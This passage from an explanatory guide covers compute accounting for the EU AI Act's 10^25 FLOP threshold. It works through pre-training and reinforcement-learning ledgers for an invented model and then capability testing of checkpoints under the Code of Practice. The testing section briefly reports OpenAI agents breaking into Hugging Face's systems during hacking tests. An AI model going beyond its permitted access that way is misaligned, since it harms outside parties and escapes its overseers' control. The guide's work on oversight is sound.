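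Utilisation is well below 100% even in a good run, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Engineers usually measure utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the cluster processes per second by 6 · P, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. Monitoring software may display a different "GPU utilisation", which only measures how much of the time a chip is busy. Using that figure would make the estimate far too high, since a chip can be busy all day and still achieve only 40% of its peak speed.

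The peak speed has to match the number format the chip uses. It roughly doubles when a chip switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, so using the wrong figure from the data sheet can double or halve the estimate. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the smallest format, which errs on the high side.

Outsiders often have to guess the number format and the utilisation. OpenAI said only that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

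Researchers disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because hardware estimates usually depend on an assumed utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum considers counting operations more precise, but accepts a hardware estimate based on chip time for a first assessment. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique and reveals less about a model's design.

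These reasons are stronger for a regulator than for a developer planning a run. The developer knows how many parameters and tokens it intends to use, but has to predict the utilisation. It should therefore estimate the total by counting operations and use the hardware formula to work out how long the run will take.

### Checking one method against the other

Erben and colleagues also want developers to report both estimates, so that regulators can look for discrepancies. This check is weaker if the developer calculates utilisation from the number of tokens per second, because the number of chips and their peak speed then cancel out, and N · L · H · U becomes 6 · P · D. A mistake in the number of parameters would affect both estimates equally, so they would still agree. Comparing them would only show whether the developer's chip records match its token records.

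Using a utilisation figure from earlier runs makes the check more independent but less precise. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of at most 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 73 days to perform 4.06 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider usual for large models. At 20% utilisation, they would need about 145 days, which also roughly fits. This check can therefore expose a total that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not one that is wrong by a third.

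One of the Commission's own examples shows why comparing the two estimates is still worthwhile. The annex lists a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that this amounts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To use that much compute in ordinary training, such a small model would have to process about 110 trillion tokens, three times the highest token count the annex gives for any other language model. Either utilisation was far below 50%, or the chips spent much of their time on other work, such as running a larger teacher model. A developer that found a gap like this between its own estimates would have to find the cause before relying on either estimate.

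### A plan for the invented model

The invented model's total of 10.4 × 10^24 FLOP included training that its developer had not planned at the start. Before pre-training, the developer expects to use less. It plans to train a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. An existing model with 400 billion parameters will generate 2 trillion tokens, and the developer will include the best of them in the training data. In reinforcement learning, the new model will produce 1 trillion tokens of rollouts and learn from half of them.

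| Stage | Calculation | Computation (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 120 billion × 10 trillion | 7.20 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.60 |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 120 billion × 1 trillion | 0.24 |
| Learning from rollouts | 6 × 120 billion × 0.5 trillion | 0.36 |
| **Planned total** | | **9.40** |

The synthetic data adds more than a fifth to the pre-training figure because the model that generates it is large, even though each token takes only a forward pass.

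For pre-training, the developer has 4,096 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run takes about 51 days. It would take 69 days at 30% utilisation and 41 days at 50%. The computation stays at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP in each case because the number of tokens is the same. If the developer instead trained for a fixed 51 days, the computation would range from 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP at 50%.

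Spare chip time is another reason to plan in tokens. Suppose the developer books the cluster for 60 days in case of delays. Hardware failures may not use up much of the extra time. During Llama 3's training, chips failed about every three hours, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by 1%. If the run finishes on schedule, the remaining days would allow another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The plan leaves 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so using all the spare days for more training would take the model across it.

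### The 30% margin

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin because a precise total can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. For the planned 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin gives a range from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, which includes the threshold. The whole range would fall below the threshold only if the estimate were under about 7.7 × 10^24, and above it only if the estimate were over about 1.4 × 10^25. Whether a range that includes the threshold already requires notification depends on what the developer can reasonably foresee.

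The margin applies to the estimate and doesn't move the threshold. If the invented model ends up at 10.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the planned figure was only about 10% too low, which is a good forecast by the Commission's standard. But the model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, so the duties apply.

Outsiders could rarely meet this standard. Epoch AI gives its highest confidence rating to estimates it expects to be within a factor of three. For an estimate of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, that means a range from 3.1 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can estimate much more accurately because it knows the model's design and decides how much training to do. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about its own later decisions.

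### Low, central and high cases

A developer can show where the uncertainty comes from by calculating a low, a central and a high case for each stage and writing down the assumption behind each one. This is more useful than applying a flat 30% in each direction. Here are three cases for the invented model, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Stage | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
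| Synthetic data | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **8.3** | **9.4** | **11.9** |

Pre-training compute varies least between the low and high cases. The developer has fixed the number of parameters, and the low case assumes that training stops after 9.5 trillion tokens. The high case assumes all 10 trillion tokens and adds the compute for attention, in the same proportion as in the detailed calculation for Llama 3.1. This addition is small relative to the whole run, but it takes up most of the margin below the threshold.

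For synthetic data, the low case assumes that 1.5 trillion tokens are enough. The high case includes input tokens, which are easy to overlook. The 400-billion-parameter model has to process its instructions and any source documents, and each input token takes a forward pass, just as each generated token does. If the model processes one input token for every two it generates, the total is 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. A developer that generates the data before pre-training can replace this part of the estimate with a figure from its records.

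Reinforcement learning is the least predictable stage. The low case assumes half the planned computation, because the model might reach its targets early. The high case assumes three times the planned amount, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training would then take 20% of the computation spent on training the model itself, the same share that Erben and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning makes up only 6% of the planned total, but it accounts for almost half the difference between the central and high cases.

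The stages are unlikely to all reach their high cases, but one high case can be enough to push the total over the threshold. With the other stages at their central values, the high case for synthetic data brings the total to 10.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the high case for reinforcement learning brings it to 10.6 × 10^24. The attention correction alone leaves the total at 9.9 × 10^24. The developer should therefore recalculate the total whenever someone proposes more reinforcement learning or another batch of synthetic data, even if pre-training is going to plan.

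The 30% margin would also let a developer in any of the three cases report a figure on either side of the threshold. The estimates range from 8.3 × 10^24 to 11.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 30% margin around any figure between about 9.2 × 10^24 and 11.8 × 10^24 covers that whole range. The developer's choice is still limited because it must use its best judgement and document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. If it reports 9.4 × 10^24, it should be able to explain why it expects to need only 1 trillion tokens of rollouts, especially if its last model needed 3 trillion.

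## Keeping the count during pre-training and post-training

The developer of the hypothetical model starts pre-training with a forecast of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, only 6% below the threshold. Once pre-training starts, the European Commission wants developers to monitor compute closely but doesn't prescribe a method. A practical method is to keep a running ledger with an entry for every job. A job is any piece of work that engineers launch on the chips as a unit, such as a week of pre-training or a batch of data generation.

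### What to record for each job

Each entry should let the developer calculate the job's computation twice, once from tokens and once from chips. For the first calculation, the entry should record the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, separating tokens the model was trained on from those it only processed or generated. For the second, it should record the type, number and location of the chips, the number format, the hours and the utilisation.

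The entry also needs to record the job's lineage (the checkpoint it started from and the checkpoint or data set it produced) and its purpose. The purpose matters because, for example, generating training data and running a capability test can look identical in the chip records, but only the compute used to generate training data counts toward the total.

Here is the invented model's ledger at the end of training, by which time the developer has made reinforcement learning three times as long as planned. (The total of 10.4 × 10^24 in the comparison of counting standards came from a slightly different mix of stages.)

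| Job | Starting point | Tokens | Active parameters | Chip-hours | Utilisation | Computation (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Existing model | 2 trillion | 400 billion | 3.0 million | 15% | 1.60 |
| Pre-training | Random parameters | 10 trillion | 120 billion | 5.1 million | 40% | 7.20 |
| Generating rollouts | Pre-trained checkpoint | 3 trillion | 120 billion | 2.7 million | 8% | 0.72 |
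| Learning from rollouts | Pre-trained checkpoint | 1.5 trillion | 120 billion | 0.9 million | 34% | 1.08 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **10.60** |

Engineers should record a job's purpose when they launch it. The Commission excludes failed experiments from the count but not rejected samples, so engineers who already knew the result would be tempted to choose whichever label lowered it.

The purpose field determines how much of the cluster's activity outside the final training run counts towards the model. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the information company Thomson Reuters trained an open model further for legal, tax and news work, with at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. They put the chip costs of the final training run at under $450,000 and the cost of the whole project at about $40 million. The larger figure includes staff and outside experts, but most of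 it paid for research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. In a project like this, the final run is a small part of the activity on the cluster.

Casper and colleagues propose a similar record for regulators. It would describe each activity and its purpose, list any open resources the activity relied on, show the calculation with its estimates, and state the resulting compute and cost. A developer that keeps its ledger in this form can show an auditor why it left a job out of the count.

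### Adding up the jobs behind one model

To find a model's total compute, the developer works backwards from the released checkpoint. It adds the compute used by the job that produced the checkpoint, then by the job that produced that job's starting point, and so on back to the random initial parameters. It also adds the compute used to generate any private training data for these jobs. If two routes lead back to the same job, as when the developer merges two versions of one base model, it counts that job once. Since the Commission treats parallel versions as one model, the developer should keep a second total that includes the other branches.

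Data sets need their own entries because several teams may use them. Suppose a central team uses 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate worked solutions, and two other teams each train a model on them. The Commission's rule covers any model trained on private synthetic data and doesn't provide for dividing the computation between models, so each model's total rises by the full 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding only half to each would make both totals too low.

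Some jobs are so small that an estimate is enough. Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B. Pre-training its base model, Llama 3.1, took about 80,000 times as much. The developer can group such small jobs on a single line of its compute record, as long as it occasionally checks that they are still small.

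### Reconciling tokens with chips

The token count is usually more precise, but it misses any job that nobody logged. The cluster's scheduling software or the cloud company's bill covers every job, so the developer should compare the chip-hours in those records with its own ledger before it compares FLOP. If the bill for the invented model shows 12.5 million chip-hours and the ledger shows only 11.6 million, the missing 0.9 million might be idle time. At pre-training utilisation, they could also contain 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, more than twice the margin in the original plan.

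Next, the developer compares the two counts for each large job. The comparison requires a utilisation figure that doesn't come from the run's own token records. Engineers can get one from a short test in which profiling software counts the operations in a few training steps.

In such a test, the invented model's chips achieve 43% of their peak speed. Over the 5.06 million chip-hours of pre-training, that would give 7.75 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 7.20 × 10^24 from the token count. According to the logs, the chips were idle for 4% of the time, which explains 0.31 × 10^24 of the difference, and repeated lost steps for another 1.4%, which explains 0.11 × 10^24. The remaining 0.13 × 10^24 is less than 2% of the pre-training compute. A planned margin of 0.6 × 10^24 is enough to cover it, but a margin of 0.1 × 10^24 wouldn't be.

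Steps are lost when hardware fails, because the chips restart from the last checkpoint and repeat everything they did after it. Llama 3's 16,384 chips had a failure about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the invented model's 4,096 chips would have one every 12 hours, or about 100 during pre-training. If the software saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes, each failure wastes ten minutes of work on average, or about 17 hours in all.

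Whether the token count includes these steps depends on the software. A counter stored in the checkpoint is restored along with it and leaves them out, while a separate counter includes them. The Commission doesn't mention repeated steps. Leaving them out is reasonable because the lost parameters never reach the final model, but a developer should know if that choice determines whether it is above or below the threshold. Detailed failure logs are impractical for very large clusters. A cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of logs for each chip.

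Recomputing activations can cause a much larger gap. If the software recomputes all of them, each training step includes a second forward pass, and the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. Some monitoring tools measure all the operations the chips perform, so they would show a utilisation of 53% for a run whose useful utilisation is 40%. From the higher figure, the developer would calculate 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training instead of 7.2 × 10^24. The planned total would rise from 9.4 × 10^24 to 11.8 × 10^24, and the developer would notify the Commission because of operations that the guidelines exclude.

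Averaging across different types of chip causes errors in the computation count. Suppose a job uses equal numbers of Nvidia's H100 and older A100 chips for the same length of time. The H100s have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieve 40% of it, while the A100s have a peak of 312 trillion and achieve 50%. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation overstates the computation by about 6%, because the faster chips have the lower utilisation. Recording each type of chip separately avoids this error.

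When a model is trained at several sites, it is easy to count tokens twice. Each site processes part of every batch and the central training program records the whole batch, so adding the sites' token counts to the central count doubles the total. Using only the sites' counts may miss a site run by another company. The developer should use the central count for tokens and add up chip-hours across the sites.

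Erben and colleagues recommend combining the two estimates with the harmonic mean, a type of average that lies closer to the smaller number. This suits a regulator who can't tell which estimate is better, but a developer can investigate, so it should look for the mistake instead of averaging the estimates. In the recomputation example, the harmonic mean of 7.2 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP is about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP too high, while the estimate from the token count is correct.

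### Why post-training is harder to meter

In pre-training, one program does almost all the computation, and its step counter gives the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning divides the computation between two systems, each with its own logs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which one group of chips generates rollouts with software designed to produce text quickly. A second group trains the model on those rollouts and sends the updated parameters back to the first.

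Standard tools may record only the computation used for parameter updates. VERL, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, reports utilisation for these updates but not for generating rollouts, according to *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of training small models to plan with tools. *Planner-R1* therefore leaves generation out of its own computation totals, though it says generation should be of the same order of magnitude as the updates. A log with this omission would show 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented model's reinforcement learning instead of 1.80 × 10^24, and the model's total would appear to be 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

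Estimating compute from chip-hours can instead produce an overcount. Generating text one token at a time leaves chips waiting for data from memory, so the chips generating text for the invented model run at only 8% of their peak speed, compared with 34% for the chips updating its weights. Applying the 34% to both groups would give 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the true figure. If customers or other teams use the same chips at the same time, the hours may be impossible to divide, because chips don't measure utilisation separately for each program. The developer then needs either dedicated chips or a token count.

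Counting tokens at each step is more reliable. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on hard problems, adds up the computation after every training round. It uses the usual 2 operations per parameter per token for generation and 6 for updates, and counts the tokens in prompts as well as rollouts. The software may process a prompt only once for several rollouts, so counting it every time can make the total slightly too high. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, a prompt has at most 2,048 tokens and a rollout up to 14,336, so for full-length rollouts the excess is at most a seventh of the generation count.

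Some methods also run each rollout through a fixed reference model and compare the probabilities, to stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this as one more forward pass, which brings the total to 10 operations per parameter per token if every token is generated, checked and used for training. For the invented model, checking all 3 trillion rollout tokens against a reference model of the same size would add 0.72 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither the method in the example nor Khatri and colleagues' basic method uses a reference model, so the developer has to look at its own procedure before choosing a formula.

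The meter also has to count rollouts before filtering. Developers commonly drop a problem if all the attempts at it receive the same score, because the model can't learn from comparing them. They may also sample until one attempt succeeds. If that takes 50 attempts of equal length, generating them takes about 17 times as much computation as one update on the successful attempt. A count based on the training files would miss almost all of the computation used to generate the attempts.

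Synthetic data causes similar difficulties, especially when a shared service generates it, because the service may record who sent a request but not which model the output will train. Requiring a data set label with every large request would solve this. A developer that buys text generated by another company's model has no chip records and may not know the model's number of parameters either. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the computation used to generate such text from the market price of computing. The estimate is rough because the price of a request also covers profit and other costs, but it is better than entering zero.

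Developers also tend to change the length of reinforcement learning during the run. Pre-training normally ends when the model has processed the planned number of tokens. Reinforcement learning can continue with the same problems for several passes, and a team has good reason to continue while scores are rising. Khatri and colleagues show that a developer can partly predict when this will happen. They describe the score R after an amount of computation C as an S-shaped curve:

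R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 chip-hours.

Suppose the invented model starts with a score of 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to the planned 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The planned training would raise the score to 40%, and three times as much would raise it to 50%. Stopping exactly at the threshold would give about 47%. A manager who sees this curve early in the run can expect a request for more training, and can also see that each further gain takes more compute as the score nears the ceiling.

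The curve has limits as a planning tool. It applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, so a team that introduces new problems may have reason to continue training after the old curve has flattened. Khatri and colleagues tested it mainly on mathematics problems similar to those in training. They also measured computation in chip-hours, which a developer has to convert to FLOP before adding them to the total.

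### How much computation reinforcement learning takes

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training computation, according to Epoch AI. That share has since fallen, but estimates of how much computation reinforcement learning uses differ even for the well-documented R1-Zero. Epoch AI puts it at about a fifth of the computation used in pre-training, while Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%, based on 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips.

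The lower figure appears to be a ratio of chip-hours, since it implies about 2.7 million hours of pre-training, which matches what DeepSeek reported for the base model. The ratio of FLOP could be higher if utilisation differed, but not by enough to reach a fifth. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 for this kind of work. Even at 100% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 hours would yield only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11% of the pre-training total. With 8-bit numbers throughout, reaching a fifth would still take more than 90% of peak speed, far above what training runs achieve. The estimate of a fifth is almost certainly too high for R1-Zero, if the reported hours are right. The finished R1 model went through further training stages, so its share may be somewhat larger.

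The invented model's high case for reinforcement learning used a similar share, which is cautious for a model of R1's generation but may not be for later ones. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning computation more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that computation for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training computation grew four- to fivefold a year.

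Growth that fast could only be temporary. Starting from 3.75%, reinforcement learning would match a fixed amount of pre-training within four to seven months. After that, it would need more chips than the largest training runs, and could grow only as fast as companies added capacity or moved it from other work. Neither source gives a share for a leading model of 2026, so a developer shouldn't assume that the trend continued or that it stopped at a particular level. The share in its own last model is a better guide, provided the developer calculates it in FLOP rather than chip-hours. In the invented model's ledger, reinforcement learning takes 41% of the chip-hours spent on training the model itself but only 20% of the FLOP.

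### Projecting the crossing date

The simplest projection divides the computation left by the rate of use:

Days until crossing = (10^25 − computation so far) / computation per day

The formula is useless for planning unless the current job continues until the crossing. The invented model's ledger starts at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the synthetic data, and pre-training adds about 0.14 × 10^24 a day. After 30 days, the total is 5.8 × 10^24, and the formula predicts a crossing 30 days later. But pre-training ends after 51 days, at 8.8 × 10^24. During the pause that follows, the rate is zero and the formula predicts no crossing.

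For a better projection, the developer lists every remaining job with its expected computation, start date and daily rate, then adds the jobs in order until the total passes 10^25. If it never does, the developer doesn't expect to cross the threshold. Once a job is running, the developer replaces its planned rate with the measured one. Proposed jobs stay in a separate version of the schedule until someone approves them. If a developer updates a model continuously, without distinct runs, it can add up the computation planned for a fixed period, such as the next six months.

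The projected crossing date becomes more sensitive to small errors as the total approaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold. At 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a rate of 0.05 × 10^24 a day, the crossing is 14 days away. If the recorded total is 2% too low, the crossing is only about 10 days away. The developer should therefore calculate an early date from the highest plausible total and rate, and use that date for its preparations.

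### Setting alert levels

The Commission sets no levels at which a developer should act before reaching the threshold. The levels used here, 50%, 80% and 90%, are illustrative.

At 50%, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer could check that the ledger is complete and replace the plan's assumptions with measured figures. It still has time to correct its records at this point, and even a large error is unlikely to mean that the model has already crossed the threshold. At 80%, the developer could require approval for any job outside the plan and reconcile the two counts every week. At 90%, it could update the projection daily and prepare a notification.

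The higher levels also allow for errors in the count. A run recorded at 80% of the threshold has already reached it if the true total is 25% higher than the ledger shows, and at 90% a true total about 11% higher is enough. A developer whose two counts regularly differ by more than these margins should set its levels lower. A developer that can explain all but 2% of the difference could set the last level closer to the threshold.

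Alerts based only on past use come too late for some decisions, so the developer also needs an alert on the forecast. The invented model's planned total is already 94% of the threshold, so its developer knows before training starts that the model will pass all three levels. Whenever someone proposes a new job, a longer run or another batch of data, the software should recalculate the expected total and, if it exceeds 10^25, send the proposal to whoever is responsible for notification. A second alert could apply to the high case, which for the invented model exceeds the threshold from the start.

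### How the invented model crosses the threshold

After pre-training, the developer spends two weeks on tests and preparation, then starts reinforcement learning on the same 4,096 chips. It assigns 3,072 of them to generating rollouts and 1,024 to learning. Together they perform about 0.05 × 10^24 useful FLOP a day, roughly a third of the rate during pre-training.

| Day | Event | Total so far (10^24 FLOP) |
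|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pre-training starts | 1.6 |
| 24 | The total reaches the 50% alert | 5.0 |
| 46 | The total reaches the 80% alert | 8.0 |
| 51 | Pre-training ends | 8.8 |
| 65 | Reinforcement learning starts | 8.8 |
| 69 | The total reaches the 90% alert | 9.0 |
| 75 | The developer approves the extension | 9.3 |
| 77 | Reinforcement learning would have ended under the original plan | 9.4 |
| 89 | The total reaches the threshold | 10.0 |
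| 101 | Reinforcement learning ends | 10.6 |

On day 75, scores are still rising and the team asks to extend the reinforcement learning stage from 0.6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model entered the stage 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so it will cross two-thirds of the way through the longer stage, on day 89. That is more than five weeks after pre-training ended.

When the developer approves the extension on day 75, the forecast rises from 9.4 × 10^24 to 10.6 × 10^24. The developer now knows that the model will cross the threshold, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins that day. Alerts based on past use don't go off then, because the total passed 90% six days earlier and won't reach 100% for another two weeks. If the developer waited for the ledger to reach 10^25, it would discover the crossing on the day the notification was due.

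The developer could still avoid crossing the threshold by ending reinforcement learning before day 89. It would have to decide this before approving the full extension, and allow for errors in the ledger. The reconciliation of pre-training left 0.13 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, so a cautious developer would stop about three days early, on day 86.

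## Testing capabilities during training

Ending reinforcement learning on day 86 would keep the invented model just below 10^25 FLOP, but the model would be almost as capable as the version that crosses the threshold three days later. The developer can't tell from the compute count which safeguards the model needs, because those depend on what the model can do. A model that can write a working attack on a well-protected browser needs tighter security than one that can't, even if both took the same computation to train.

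Waiting until training ends to test a model's capabilities is risky, because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards the company added afterwards, some of which took weeks to put in place. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability early has time to build such safeguards before the ability grows further.

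### What the Code of Practice requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes two levels of testing for companies that sign its safety chapter. Signatories run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, throughout the model's life. They also carry out a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

Each signatory runs the lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses in advance and must justify in a written safety framework. The Code sets no interval between these points, but suggests defining them by criteria such as time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computation available when the model runs, or the model's affordances (what it can reach and do, for example through tools). If the results raise concern, the signatory must broaden or deepen the assessment, or start the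 full one.

The full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse earlier results that still apply, so a good series of checkpoint tests saves work before release.

Signatories define "systemic risk tiers", based on the model's capabilities, to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. A signatory whose model passes its highest tier therefore has to add a new one. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, signatories may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

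Signatories must also apply a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the test, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and people getting around safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

A signatory to the Code may continue development only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must act if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be. In effect, it must pause training if the necessary safeguards aren't ready. But each signatory defines its own risk tiers, safety margin and trigger points, so two signatories could follow the Code and stop training at very different levels of model capability.

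The developer of the invented model had planned to stay below the compute threshold, so it may have tested little before approving the extension on day 75. It can partly catch up by testing the checkpoints it saved earlier in the run.

### Testing a checkpoint

Suppose instead that the developer plans its tests from the start. It uses 200 automatically scored hacking exercises and decides that a success rate of 60% would put the model in the next risk tier. The model and all the scores here are invented.

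| Trigger point | Day | Total so far (10^24 FLOP) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of pre-training | 13 | 3.4 | 6% |
| Half of pre-training | 26 | 5.2 | 10% |
| End of pre-training | 51 | 8.8 | 18% |
| Planned end of reinforcement learning | 77 | 9.4 | 34% |
| Compute threshold | 89 | 10.0 | 41% |
| End of the extended stage | 101 | 10.6 | 46% |

The developer should also test before widening access, for example before staff start using the model or before it gets an internet connection. Wider access can make a model more dangerous without changing its parameters.

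Checkpoints from the middle of pre-training tend to look weaker than they should. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run, which noticeably reduces the model's errors, and earlier checkpoints haven't had this benefit. The developer can correct for this by running a shortened version of the final phase on a copy of the checkpoint and testing the result.

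A checkpoint that hasn't been fine-tuned continues text instead of following instructions, so it may fail an exercise that it has the knowledge to solve. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the developer can compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. For exercises with tools, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on a small set of examples that show how to follow instructions and use the tools. The developer should use the same examples for every checkpoint, or it won't know whether a higher score comes from the checkpoint or from better fine-tuning. The examples should not teach the copy to refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would hide the ability being tested.

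Automated tests take little computation. If the model makes ten attempts at each of the 200 exercises and generates 100,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 200 million tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for pre-training. The Commission also excludes diagnostic work from the count. The scarce resource is the time of specialists who can design exercises, check odd results and look for abilities that the automated tests miss.

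The developer needs specialists before the score reaches 60%, so it sets an alert at a lower score. With 200 exercises, chance alone can move the score by about 7 percentage points in either direction. In the developer's previous model, the score never rose by more than 13 points between two tests, and specialists with better tools raised it by another 10 points. Subtracting all three amounts from 60% puts the alert at 30%. This level is cautious because it allows for all three effects occurring together and in the same direction.

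The model's score passes the alert on day 77, at 34%. Specialists then test the same checkpoint with better tools and more time, and it succeeds in 45% of the exercises. This is still below the tier, but another 13-point gain would bring the score to 58%, close enough that random error could cause the test to miss a crossing. The developer should prepare the next tier's safeguards before continuing training, or test much more often. At the end of training, the model scores 57% in the specialists' tests. Given an uncertainty of 7 points, the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the tier.

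Some policies leave the size of the margin to judgment. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. With a numerical margin, the developer has to state its assumptions before it sees the score, although the number isn't necessarily more accurate than a judgment.

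### Indicators for three kinds of capability

Cyber tests are the easiest to automate because a computer can check whether an attack worked. ExploitBench, which OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Finding an unknown flaw is harder, and attacking a well-protected system from start to finish is harder still. A developer can use simpler exercises at early checkpoints and reserve real browsers and operating systems for expert tests.

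Biological ability is harder to test because developers can't let people try to make a weapon with the model's help, so they rely on substitutes. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and others published in 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. It measures whether a model can give practical advice that textbooks leave out. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own fields, and the best model at the time scored about 44%. A high score doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the advice. An uplift study measures that more directly by comparing how well people do a harmless laboratory task with and without the model, but it takes far too long to run at every checkpoint.

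The right test also depends on which users the threshold covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people who have basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. Another covers models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Testing how much a model helps beginners provides little evidence about the second threshold, because a well-funded team already has the basic skills.

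RE-Bench, which the testing organization METR published in 2024, tests AI research skills by giving models seven open-ended engineering problems and comparing their results with those of human experts. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Both measure performance on individual tasks, while Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns the output of a whole company. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) by nine in a year, so doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. No checkpoint test can directly measure whether a model has crossed this threshold, and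 much of the evidence appears only after researchers start using the model.

Perplexity is a more general indicator, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between five equally likely tokens. Developers can calculate perplexity for any checkpoint with little compute and without fine-tuning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations.

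Perplexity alone would be a poor warning signal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains come largely from reinforcement learning, the stage in which the invented model's score rises most. A developer also can't tell from perplexity whether a model has improved at chemistry or at poetry.

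### How developers decide when to test

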